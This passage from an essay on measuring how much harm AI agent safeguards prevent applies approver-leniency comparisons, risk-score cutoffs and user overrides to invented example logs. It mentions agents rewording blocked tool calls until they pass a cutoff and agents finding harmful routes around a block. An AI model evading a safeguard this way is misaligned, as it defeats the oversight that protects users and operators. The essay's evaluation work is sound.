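| Lenient | 50,000 | 49,700 | 300 | 159 |
| All | 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 198 |

The lenient approvers let 400 more actions run, and 120 more harms occurred. The marginal harm rate is 120 / 400, or 30%, which is 150 times the rate among executed actions.

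This rate covers only 400 of the 1,000 blocked actions. If monotonicity holds, both groups would have blocked the other 600: the 300 that the lenient approvers blocked and, because the groups received similar actions, about 300 of the 700 that the strict approvers blocked. Anywhere from none to all of these 600 could have been harmful, so the blocks prevented between 120 and 720 harmful actions, and block precision is between 12% and 72%. This assumes that no harm follows a block.

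The range doesn't actually depend on monotonicity. Let h be the number of harmful actions among the lenient approvers' 300 blocks. Their 50,000 actions then included 159 + h harmful ones. Apart from chance, the strict approvers received the same number, and 39 of those ran, so they blocked 120 + h. Adding the two groups gives:

prevented harm = h + (120 + h) = 120 + 2h

Since h can be anything from 0 to 300, the range is again 120 to 720. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) proves more generally that monotonicity does not narrow the range when one of the two outcomes is already known, as when a detained defendant cannot commit pretrial misconduct. Monotonicity is still needed to interpret the 30% as the harm rate of a particular set of actions.

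Chen and colleagues' exact formula fails here, as it did for the invented judges. A harm rate of 30% for all actions would mean 30,000 harmful actions, but the log can contain at most 1,198.

For some decisions the company doesn't need to know h. If it sent every action to the lenient approvers, it could expect about 318 harms and 600 blocks per 100,000 actions. With only strict approvers, it could expect 78 harms and 1,400 blocks. The results would be much harder to predict if the company told the strict approvers to allow as many actions as the lenient ones. In their study of New York bail judges, Kolesár and colleagues found that random assignment alone gave no useful limits on the effect of such a quota. The strict judges might release people whom no judge had released before, and nobody knows how those people would behave.

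### Checking the assignment

*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) offers a checklist for studies of this kind and applies it to 32,514 US patent applications. The checklist starts with how cases reach decision-makers. Patent examiners specialize, so the researchers compare only examiners in the same technical unit and year. A study of agent actions would similarly compare only reviewers who worked on the same queue during the same shift.

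The next step is to check whether the groups received similar actions. The example log contains 900 file deletions, counting both blocked and executed ones. Random assignment would usually give each group between 421 and 479 of them, so a split of 600 to 300 would be strong evidence that the assignment wasn't random.

Even small imbalances matter because the formula divides them by a small difference in leniency. If the lenient approvers received 40 extra harmful actions that either group would have let run, less than 0.1% of their caseload, the estimated marginal harm rate would rise by 10 percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore put each recorded feature through the same calculation as the outcome, which shows how large an imbalance is on the scale of the final estimate. In the patent data, one of eight features differed significantly at the 5% level and none at the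 1% level.

### Effects other than the decision

An approver can affect harm in ways other than its decision, for example through the reason it gives the agent for a block. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex receives a rationale with each denial and goes on to find an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. If the strict approvers in the example log write better explanations, and those explanations prevented 40 harms later in the session, the true marginal rate is 80 / 400, or 20%, instead of 30%.

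Besides blocking actions, auto mode scans material from outside sources for planted instructions and warns Claude about them, so blocks may account for only part of any drop in harm after a switch to auto mode.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest looking for such effects by comparing what happens after assignment, such as how long a patent examiner takes. For approvers of agent actions, an analyst could compare response times and the length of denial messages. A simpler solution is to send the agent the same message no matter who blocks the action.

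Harm from reroutes is different because it is part of the effect of a block. If the analyst counts all harm in a session under its assigned approver, the formula estimates the average net harm prevented per additional block, Y(run) − Y(block), instead of the harm rate. Then 120 is no longer a firm minimum for prevented harm, since some of the other 600 blocks may have caused more harm than they prevented.

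### When approvers differ in skill

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) show in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* that differences in skill can break monotonicity. Among the radiologists they studied, differences in skill explained about 40% of the variation in pneumonia diagnosis rates. A less skilled radiologist who worries about missing a case may diagnose more patients with pneumonia and still miss more of those who have it.

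Model approvers can differ in the same way. According to Trębacz and colleagues, more powerful models are better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wants, so a new version may block fewer actions and catch more of the harmful ones. For example, an old version might block 700 of 50,000 actions and let 100 harms through, while a new one blocks 300 and lets 60 through. The new version is more lenient, so the formula gives (60 − 100) / 400, or −10%. A harm rate can't be negative, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

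Smaller violations can produce a plausible but wrong answer. In the example log, suppose the strict approvers would have allowed 100 of the 300 actions that the lenient ones blocked, and 10 of those 100 were harmful. Then 130 of the 500 actions that only the strict approvers block would be harmful. The true harm rate for those 500 actions would be 26%, but the formula would still give 30%.

*Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) presents a test that can detect some violations. If two approvers are equally lenient and monotonicity holds, they would make the same decision on every action, so their harm totals should differ only by chance. Suppose two approvers each let 49,500 of 50,000 actions run, and one has 60 harms while the other has 140. The difference is 80, and chance would rarely produce one above 28. So monotonicity fails, the assignment wasn't random,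 or the approvers affect harm in some other way, but the test can't identify which.

It also needs several approvers who differ in leniency. With only the two groups in the example log, any marginal harm rate between 0 and 100% is compatible with the assumptions.

Frandsen and colleagues also propose a weaker condition, average monotonicity. For each action, the approvers who would allow it must be more lenient on average than those who would block it. Suppose four approvers with equal caseloads let 98.4%, 98.8%, 99.2% and 99.6% of actions run:

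| Approvers who would allow the action | Their average leniency | Average leniency of the others | Average monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.8% and 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.8% | Holds |
| 98.4% and 99.2% | 98.8% | 99.2% | Fails |

Both actions violate ordinary monotonicity, because a stricter approver would allow what a more lenient one would block. If the weaker condition holds for every action, the estimate is still a weighted average with no negative weights. With only two approvers, the two conditions are the same, so an analyst who pools all approvers into a strict group and a lenient group gains nothing from the weaker condition.

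Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues test average monotonicity by estimating the characteristics of the marginal cases. In the example log, suppose the strict approvers let 150 file deletions run and the lenient ones 350. The extra 200 deletions make up half of the 400 marginal actions. A share below zero or above 100%, by more than chance could explain, would suggest that average monotonicity fails. The same calculation shows which actions the 30% doesn't cover. Neither group let any uploads of secrets run, so the outcomes of all 80 are unknown.

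Evidence from courts is mixed. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) rejected the combined assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession cases. However, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite Sigstad (2026), who studied panels of judges ruling on the same cases and found that violations of monotonicity were common but too mild to bias the estimates much.

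Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers offers a similar direct comparison. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed, so auto mode was almost uniformly stricter on these commands. But monotonicity also has to hold for harmless commands, which the comparison doesn't cover. In ordinary use people reject 3% of permission prompts, perhaps often because they dislike the agent's approach, and auto mode might allow many of those actions.

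When the approvers are models, a company can check monotonicity directly by running both versions on every recorded action, without executing anything, and counting the actions that only the more lenient version blocks. Each version should judge each action several times, so that random variation isn't mistaken for a real disagreement.

### Why rare harm requires many actions

For rare events, the variance of a count is roughly equal to the count itself. If r is the marginal harm rate, then:

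standard error ≈ √(total harms + r² × total blocks) ÷ difference in blocks

In the example log this is √(198 + 0.09 × 1,000) ÷ 400, or about 4.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 22% to 38%. With a tenth as many actions, the interval would be 4% to 56%. The interval would be equally wide in a log of 100,000 actions where blocks and harms were both ten times rarer.

In the invented bail example, 2,000 cases gave an interval of 16% to 44%. A safeguard like the one in the example log would need about 35,000 reviewed actions for the same precision, because its approvers' leniency differs by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 20 in the bail example. In OpenAI's snapshot, 7.2% of actions needed review, so it would take about 1.4 million proposed actions to produce 100,000 reviewed ones.

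These intervals assume that each action was assigned to an approver separately. If whole sessions go to one approver, the analyst has to treat the session as the unit, as Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues advise. The interval is then wider when harms cluster in a few sessions.

Running the strict version in the background makes the estimate more precise. The analyst can identify the 400 or so actions that the lenient version allowed but the strict version would have blocked, and count their harms directly. The margin of error falls from about 8 percentage points to 4.5, because the analyst no longer has to compare two large groups that mostly contain the same kinds of action. The gain is even larger when the two versions seldom disagree.

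Spreading the same actions over many approvers also makes each approver's leniency harder to measure. Suppose 50 strict and 50 lenient approvers each review 1,000 actions. The strict ones block 14 on average and the lenient ones 6, but chance can easily change an individual's count by three or four. The standard method, two-stage least squares, counts these chance differences as differences in leniency. Because they come with almost no difference in harm, the estimate falls from 30% to about 19%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend an estimator called UJIVE, which measures an approver's leniency for each action using only the other actions. In their patent data, two-stage least squares gave standard errors three to four times smaller than UJIVE's, which made its biased estimates look precise.

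### Randomizing the review

The closest published work randomizes whether a review takes place, not which approver handles it. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on two simulated benchmarks and gave each proposed tool call a 50% chance of going to review instead of running directly. It estimated that review improved task success for several kinds of order handling in the retail benchmark. In the other benchmark, ToolSandbox, the effects varied with the agent and the capability tested.

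They measured task performance, so these results don't measure how much harm review prevents, but the same design could if harm were the outcome. Calls that skip review all run, so that group has a leniency of 100% and h is zero. The range of 120 to 720 would then shrink to a single estimate with only sampling error. For the most dangerous actions, a company could do this only in a simulation, where the harm rate may differ from the rate in real use.

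## Comparing actions on either side of a blocking threshold

Some safeguards give each action a risk score and block it if the score reaches a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.80, an action that scores 0.799 runs and one that scores 0.801 is blocked, although the two are almost equally risky. Regression discontinuity estimates the effect of a decision by comparing cases just below and just above a cutoff. Unlike the comparison of strict and lenient approvers, it works with a single approver.

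*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) illustrates the method with 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for a suspected clot in the lung. Guidelines recommended a scan with contrast dye if the result was above a cutoff, usually 500 ng/mL, and researchers wanted to know whether the dye damaged the kidneys. Patients above the cutoff were about 60 years old on average and those below it about 50, so comparing all the patients would have mixed the effect of the dye with that of age. The age difference was much smaller among patients near the cutoff.

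### Two uses of a cutoff

If a log records harm only from executed actions, it has no outcomes for actions that scored above the cutoff. An analyst can still measure how the harm rate changes as scores approach the cutoff and extend that trend to the cutoff. This estimates the harm rate of the marginal actions, those that a slightly higher cutoff would have allowed.

This estimate requires the average of Y(run) to be continuous at the cutoff, meaning that it doesn't jump there. The condition would fail if the safeguard gave a score of at least 0.80 to every command that matches a list of dangerous patterns. Actions just above the cutoff would then be much riskier than the trend below it suggests.

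If the log records harm for whole tasks, whether or not the safeguard blocked the action, there are outcomes on both sides. The analyst fits one trend below the cutoff and another above it, and compares them at the cutoff:

net effect of a block = harm rate just below the cutoff − harm rate just above it

This is the average of Y(run) − Y(block) for marginal actions, so it includes harm from reroutes. The averages of Y(run) and Y(block) now both have to be continuous at the cutoff. As *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) explains, each outcome is observed on only one side of the cutoff, so even this comparison relies on a small extrapolation.

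In an invented example, tasks result in 11 harms per 100 when an action scores just below the cutoff and is allowed, and 5 per 100 when it scores just above and is blocked. Blocking 100 marginal actions therefore prevents 6 harms overall. If 9 of every 100 marginal actions would themselves cause harm, the trend in direct harm below the cutoff gives an estimate of 9%. This is 3 harms per 100 more than the overall reduction because blocks lead to 3 extra harms afterward.

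An analyst who has outcomes only for executed actions might record zero harm for every blocked action and then calculate the jump in harm at the threshold. That jump would simply equal the marginal harm rate, and it would wrongly imply that no harm followed the blocks.

### Extending a trend to the cutoff

Suppose the safeguard in the invented example log blocks every action that scores 0.80 or more. Just below the cutoff, the log shows:

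| Risk score | Executed actions | Harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72–0.74 | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| 0.74–0.76 | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| 0.76–0.78 | 250 | 15 | 6% |
| 0.78–0.80 | 250 | 20 | 8% |

The harm rate rises by 1 percentage point for every 0.01 increase in score. The midpoint of the last score band is 0.79, so extending this trend in a straight line gives an estimated harm rate of 9% at the cutoff. The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 12%, far above the 0.2% harm rate among all executed actions.

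At a 9% harm rate, the safeguard blocks about 11 actions near the cutoff for each harmful one it stops. Raising the cutoff to 0.81 would let perhaps 125 more actions run, and about 12 of them would do harm if the trend continues. Lowering it to 0.79 is easier to evaluate because the log already contains the outcomes of the additional actions the safeguard would block.

When outcomes are measured for whole tasks, the company can use the jump at the cutoff to guide the same decision. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (Ghosh and Wager, 2025) shows that the jump equals the change in total outcomes from moving the cutoff slightly, divided by the change in the number of cases treated. If a block prevents 0.06 harms on average and interrupting the agent is as bad as 0.02 harms, the company should lower the cutoff a little.

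This reasoning assumes that moving the cutoff doesn't change how people or agents behave. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026) studied a program in Malawi that paid students about $10 for scoring in the top 15% on an exam. At the cutoff, receiving the award improved later test scores. But the program's incentive effect was negative and more than twice as large, perhaps because the demanding target discouraged students. Similarly, users might turn off a stricter safeguard, and the jump at the old cutoff wouldn't show this.

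The 9% is weak evidence about an action that scores 0.99. The straight line predicts a 28% harm rate there, but the rate could also level off at 10% or climb to 90%. Fitting a curve to the same four bands gives the same two predictions, but the 95% interval is about 4% to 14% at the cutoff and 0 to 100% at 0.99. The highest-scoring actions may also include kinds that the safeguard always blocks. Multiplying all 1,000 blocked actions by 9% would therefore not give a sound estimate of prevented harm.

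### Choosing the range of scores

The bandwidth is the range of scores included in the analysis. A wider bandwidth reduces noise by including more actions, but the trend is more likely to bend within it. In the example, using only the top two bands also gives 9%, with an interval of about 4% to 14%.

Kolesár and Rothe (2016), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, show that a straight-line fit can mislead when it uses data from too wide a range around the cutoff. They took wage data on 170,693 men and pretended that a treatment began at age 40, so its true effect was zero. In samples of 10,000 men within 5 years of the cutoff, the 95% confidence intervals included zero 96% of the time. When the range was 15 years, they included zero only 15% of the time. With samples of 100 men, the wider range still gave 93%, because noise made the intervals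 wide enough to include zero despite the error.

An analyst should therefore repeat the estimate with narrower and wider ranges. The analyst can also hide the top band and predict its rate from the others. In the example, the lower three bands give the correct rate, 8%. When outcomes exist on both sides of the threshold, the analyst can check that no jump appears at false cutoffs, such as 0.76.

If there are few harms near the cutoff, the estimate can be too imprecise to use, even with a large log. If each band in the example had 50 actions, with 1, 2, 3 and 4 harms, the estimate would still be 9%, but the interval would run from roughly 2% to 16%. A simple check is to count the harms within the chosen range before fitting anything.

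### Scores that take only a few values

Many agent safeguards don't produce a continuous score. In *SafeHarness* (2026), a model labels each tool call safe, uncertain or unsafe, and the system converts these labels to scores of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.85. No call scores just below or above a cutoff, so there is no trend to extend.

*POLAR* (2026) describes a safeguard that admits an agent's plan if its score meets a threshold of 0.80. The 979 admitted plans had only four different scores: 0.810, 0.855, 0.990 and 1.000. The 105 plans at 0.810 are close to the threshold, but any trend fitted through the four values would depend heavily on its assumed shape.

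An analyst can detect this problem by counting the distinct scores near the cutoff. Some researchers respond by treating all cases with the same score as one cluster when they calculate uncertainty. Kolesár and Rothe advise against this because, in their wage data, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 58% of the time. They recommend setting a limit on how sharply the trend can bend and widening the interval to account for bending up to that limit. The limit has to come from knowledge of the setting, so the analyst should state it.

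### Agents that try again

Imai and colleagues explain that the method fails when people can control their scores precisely enough to choose a side of the cutoff. An agent can have some influence over its score without causing this problem, but one that rewords a blocked call until it passes comes close to having that much control.

Suppose agents reword 50 blocked calls until they score between 0.78 and 0.80, and 15 of those calls do harm. The top band then has 35 harms among 300 actions, and the estimate at the cutoff rises from 9% to 12%. The extra calls poorly represent ordinary actions near the cutoff, because agents got those scores through repeated attempts.

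The usual check is to count actions in narrow score bands and look for a pile-up just below the cutoff. The analyst can also group actions by attempt and use the score of the first one the agent proposed, before it got any feedback from the safeguard.

Tasks with several different calls are also difficult to analyze, because measuring harm per task requires choosing one score for each task. An analyst could use the highest score, which shows whether the safeguard ever blocked anything, but a block can change what the agent does next and therefore the later scores. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) studies this problem in hospital alerts, which clinicians may receive several times during one patient's stay. In one example, alerts lowered patients' risk by 4 percentage points, but an analysis of highest scores showed an increase of 1 point.

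Narrowing the range of scores didn't remove the error. Counting cases on each side of the cutoff can reveal it if alerts always push later scores in the same direction. But if alerts raise some scores and lower others, the changes can cancel out in the counts and still bias the estimate. In a simulation where alerts had no effect, Hait found a statistically significant effect in 31% of samples using the highest score, compared with 5% using the first score.

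As a safeguard, the analyst can use only the first action in each task that scores within the chosen range. The analyst can check the result against an analysis that uses each task's highest-scoring action, although a difference between the two can have other causes. Using one action per task also prevents a long task with many similar calls from making the estimate look more precise than it is.

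### Second reviews and other rules

A second-stage review makes a cutoff "fuzzy", meaning that crossing it makes a block more likely but not certain. Anthropic's two-stage classifier has such a review, though its first stage gives a yes or no instead of a score. Plotting the share of actions blocked at each score shows how fuzzy a cutoff is.

In the example, suppose that actions scoring 0.80 or more go to a reviewer, who blocks 60% of those at the cutoff. The other 40% run, and 3% of them do harm. The trend below the cutoff gives a harm rate of 9% for all actions at the cutoff, so the rate p among the blocked ones follows from:

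0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × p = 9%

The answer is 13%. It is higher than 9% because the reviewer let the safer actions through.

When harm is measured for whole tasks, the analyst divides the jump in harm at the cutoff by the jump in the share of actions blocked. The result applies to actions that the safeguard blocked only because they crossed the cutoff. The analyst must assume that crossing the cutoff affects harm only through blocks, which would not hold if a review delay caused an outage.

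Dividing by a small jump in the chance of treatment magnifies the noise in the estimate. In the study of contrast dye, the estimated effect of crossing the cutoff on a standard measure of kidney function had a 95% interval of −1.2 to 1.1. The interval for the effect of the scan itself was wider, from −4.9 to 4.0, because many patients' treatment didn't follow the cutoff.

Other rules may use the same score. If a score of 0.80 alerts the security team as well as blocking the action, the jump measures the combined effect of the alert and the block. The analyst can find these rules by listing everything in the system that uses the score. If a rule starts below the cutoff, such as extra restrictions on actions scoring 0.76 or more, the trend may break there, and the analyst should fit only scores of 0.76 or more.

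The scores also have to mean the same thing on both sides. *Hidden Tails* (2026) notes that the lender LendingClub recorded credit scores for rejected applicants, but only the midpoint of a score range for approved loans. Such a difference could create a false jump at the threshold. Comparing features recorded before the decision, such as the user's role or the type of command, can reveal other differences between the two sides.

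### Comment removal on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied the method to 412 million Facebook comments from 1.3 million adults in the United States between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and above a higher one it deleted the comment and warned its author. The cutoffs were fuzzy because user reports could lead to the removal of a low-scoring comment, and other systems could protect a high-scoring one.

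The researchers took the first comment in each thread, or by each user, that scored within 0.05 of a threshold. They then counted later comments and how many of those Facebook hid or deleted:

| Effect of deleting a comment | Average just below the threshold | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later comments in threads of up to 20 comments | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |
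| Later removals in the same threads | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| First-time offender's comments and posts over 7 days | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |
| First-time offender's removals over 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |

After 28 days, first-time offenders were posting at close to their usual rate, but Facebook was still removing or hiding less of what they wrote. Deletion had no clear effect in longer threads.

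The checks supported the design. Comments did not pile up on either side of the thresholds, and small changes in the range of scores made little difference to the results. The researchers also repeated the analysis on behavior from before the moderated comment, which deletion couldn't have affected, and found no significant jumps.

These figures leave out any harm that the deleted comment itself would have done. For an AI agent, the equivalent of later rule-breaking is harm done later in the task, after a block. Deletion reduced later rule-breaking on Facebook, whereas an agent that found a harmful way around a block would increase later harm. But people may react differently to a warning than agents do to a denial. The figures also count only the rule-breaking that Facebook's own moderation caught.

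Hiding comments on Facebook had no significant effect on later behavior. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result from randomized trials on the neighborhood network Nextdoor. Facebook already hid comments just below the deletion threshold, so the Facebook study compares deletion with hiding. Its results apply only at the thresholds Facebook used.

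More recent applications include *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), which uses the score at which X publishes a user's fact-checking note to study whether note authors keep contributing. In credit, *Financial health and liquidity smoothing* (Jordan, 2026) compares applicants just above and below the approval thresholds of Flex, a company that lets renters split their payments. Credit bureaus supply outcomes for both groups, but Flex was studying its own product. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study of this kind on a fraud filter or an agent safeguard.

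### Rules with several inputs

A safeguard may combine several inputs instead of applying a cutoff to one score. For example, it might block a payment based on its size, the age of the recipient's account and the number of earlier payments. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) shows how to use such a rule as a natural experiment. An algorithm decides only from its inputs, so when cases with nearly the same inputs fall on different sides of the boundary, the split is as good as random.

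Their method has four steps:

1. Put all inputs on a common scale.
2. For each case, generate many slightly different sets of inputs and run the algorithm on them. The share that it would treat is the "approximate propensity score".
3. Keep only cases where this share is above 0 and below 1.
4. Estimate the effect of treatment with the algorithm's decision as an instrumental variable, while controlling for the share.

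If the safeguard would block 30 of 100 slightly altered versions of a payment, the payment's score is 0.3 and it is close to the boundary. If the safeguard would block all 100, the score is 1 and the payment is excluded from the comparison. Narita and Yata prove that the data identify the effect at a given set of inputs only if the score is strictly between 0 and 1.

The researchers applied this method to US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. A simple regression suggested that each extra $1 million allowed a hospital to care for 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. The new method gave estimates ranging from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients, and the researchers concluded that the funding had little or no effect.

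To apply this method to a safeguard, the analyst needs a copy of the safeguard they can run and outcomes on both sides of the threshold, such as harm over whole tasks. The method suits inputs such as payment size better than the text of a command, where changing one character can turn a harmless deletion into a disastrous one.

### Estimating harm far from the cutoff

Angrist and Rokkanen (2012), in *Wanna Get Away?*, studied applicants to Boston's selective public schools, which admitted students based on test scores and grades. Extending fitted curves away from the admission cutoff gave unreliable results. For students 15 percentiles above the cutoff at the most selective school, the estimated effect of admission changed sign when they switched from a quadratic to a cubic curve.

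They propose a different condition, called conditional independence. Among cases that match on certain other features, the average outcome under either decision must not vary with the score. For ninth-grade applicants, earlier test results and demographic data largely satisfied this condition. The effects of admission estimated this way were similar far from the cutoff and near it.

In the four-band example, suppose that bulk deletions cause harm 10% of the time, whatever their score, and that other actions never cause harm. If bulk deletions make up 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the actions in the four bands, the harm rates are 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%. If every action at 0.99 is a bulk deletion, the harm rate there is 10%, not the 28% that the straight line predicts.

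The test is to predict harm from the other features and check whether adding the score improves the prediction. It passes if the score adds nothing. Angrist and Rokkanen run it separately on each side of the cutoff, but a log that records outcomes only for executed actions allows it only below the cutoff. If the log contains few harms, the test can pass because there is too little data to detect an improvement. It will often fail when the risk score is good, since a good score should predict harm better than a few recorded features do.

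A weaker version of the condition applies only within a chosen distance of the cutoff. The analyst might find support for it between 0.70 and 0.80, assume that it holds up to 0.90, and make no estimate for actions at 0.99. Even then, there must be executed actions with the same features as the blocked ones.

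## What user overrides reveal, and whom they leave out

Users sometimes override a block, and the action runs. The log then records its outcome. Unlike actions near a cutoff, overridden actions can have any risk score. But users choose which blocks to override, so these actions may be safer or more dangerous than those that stayed blocked, and their harm rate may not apply to the rest.

In Codex, a user who disagrees with Auto-review can open a list of up to ten recent denials and pick one to retry. According to OpenAI's documentation, this approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again, though it takes the override into account. An analyst should therefore count only overridden actions that ran.

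Some blocks seldom or never appear among overrides:

- If the agent finds another route after a block, the user has little reason to revive the original action.
- If nobody is watching the session, as in an overnight run, nobody is there to override anything.
- Some blocks allow no override. Auto mode never approves certain transfers of code or secrets, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand, according to Anthropic. The log may then contain nothing that connects the block to its outcome.

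Users can also change the outcome when they override a block. A user who makes a backup before letting a deletion run has removed most of the danger, so the harmless result doesn't show what the deletion would have done without the block.

### 200 overrides in the example log

People override blocks for at least three reasons. Some know a reason the action is safe, for instance that a database is a disposable copy, so the actions they allow are less dangerous than the ones they leave blocked. Others are in a hurry and override any block that holds up their work. If urgent work tends to involve live systems, the actions they allow could be more dangerous than the rest. Still others have stopped reading the block messages, so the actions they allow are about as dangerous as the ones they don't.

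In a variant of the invented example log, users override 200 of the 1,000 blocks, and 6 of those 200 actions (3%) cause harm. The overridden blocks prevent nothing, since the actions run anyway. Applying the 3% rate to the other 800 blocks gives 24 prevented harms, if no harm follows a block.

The true number depends on why users overrode:

| Main reason for overriding (supposed) | Harm rate of overridden actions | Harm rate of the 800 other actions if run | Prevented harm |
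|---|---|---|---|
| Users know the action is safe | 3% | 15% | 120 |
| Users have stopped reading | 3% | 3% | 24 |
| Users are in a hurry on live systems | 3% | 1% | 8 |

All three rows fit the log. The estimate of 24 is a lower bound only if users override the safer cases. If h of the 800 actions were harmful, users overrode 6 / (6 + h) of all harmful actions, compared with 20% of all blocked actions. The two shares are equal when h is 24, so if users overrode less than 20% of harmful actions, h is above 24.

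The floor is also uncertain because it is estimated from only six harms. The 95% confidence interval for the 3% is about 1.1% to 6.4%, or 9 to 51 harms among the 800.

### Testing whether users override the safer cases

One test is to compare overridden and standing blocks on their logged features. Suppose the 1,000 blocks divide like this:

| Kind of action | Overridden | Harms | Harm rate | Blocks that stood | Estimated harmful if run |
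|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File deletions | 150 | 3 | 2% | 250 | 5 |
| Everything else | 50 | 3 | 6% | 550 | 33 |
| All | 200 | 6 | 3% | 800 | 38 |

Users mostly overrode blocks on deletions, which caused harm less often than other blocked actions. Accounting for this raises the estimate from 24 to 38, which supports treating 24 as a lower bound. If the estimate had fallen, it would have meant that users were overriding blocks on the more dangerous kinds of action. This test can't detect whether users relied on facts missing from the log when choosing what to override, but replaying a random sample of the blocks they didn't override could.

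Repeat overriders provide a second test. A user who overrides nearly every block has little room to select safe cases:

| Users | Blocks | Overridden | Harms | Harm rate of overridden actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom override | 500 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Sometimes override | 400 | 80 | 1 | 1% |
| Almost always override | 100 | 90 | 5 | 6% |

In this invented case, the harm rate rises with the override rate, as expected if users override the safest actions first. If blocked actions were equally risky across users, the last row would imply about 56 harmful ones among all 1,000. Six of those ran, leaving about 50 among the 800 that stayed blocked. A flat harm rate would suggest that users don't distinguish safe blocks from dangerous ones, and a falling rate would suggest that users who rarely override pick the riskier actions.

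With only six harms, the pattern could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the last group's rate is about 2% to 12%. Heavy overriders may also do different work, a problem that random assignment of approvers avoids. The analyst should at least check that the three groups' blocks have similar logged features.

The time between a block and its override is useful too. An override within a second or two probably means the user didn't read the explanation. If quick and slow overrides of the same kinds of action lead to harm at the same rate, the users who took longer probably weren't using much extra knowledge.

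### How carefully people decide

Much of the evidence on how careful users are comes from ordinary permission prompts. Approving a prompt takes only a click, so it is easier than overriding a block. This evidence may therefore overstate how careless users are when they override blocks.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful user would do the same if only 3% of prompts deserved refusal, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Evidently they do refuse when they have something substantial to judge, although they may reject a plan because it is poorly designed rather than dangerous.

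Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid professional testers is more direct. A research vendor recruited them for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with people gradually ceasing to read the prompts. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared in a session. If testers who click quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, some of the decline reflects a change in which testers remained.

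The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have taken less care. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt, cites an earlier laboratory experiment in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The 13.6% may therefore be too low for engineers working on their own systems.

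Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result would be the same whether 14% of people caught every dangerous command or everyone caught one in seven. An analyst could look for careful users and treat their overrides as informed decisions only in the first case, because in the second no group is more careful than the rest.

Careful users are hard to identify from their other habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

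Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful by this measure (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review, for six of the seven types. If the same holds for overrides, the overrides that users review least closely come disproportionately from settings where mistakes do the most harm, and the 3% in the example log could be too high for the other blocks. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they are more useful for identifying doubtful assumptions than for measuring the size of the bias.

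Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed, less often approved destructive commands, reading secrets, and two other types of action without close review.

The nearest published test of overrides is Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). People without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group, participants decided on every action. In another, a model let 8 harmless-looking actions run and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the request.

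Participants approved 40.3% of the seven actions when they decided on everything and 46.1% when the model had referred those actions to them. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the referral made people more cautious. However, the prompt didn't describe the action as dangerous, whereas a block would. Approval also depended heavily on the action. When participants decided on everything, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels.

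### Drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors can usually override the warnings. Researchers have followed some patients whose doctors did so to see whether harm occurred. Among fields with outcome data, this is the closest to blocked AI agent actions.

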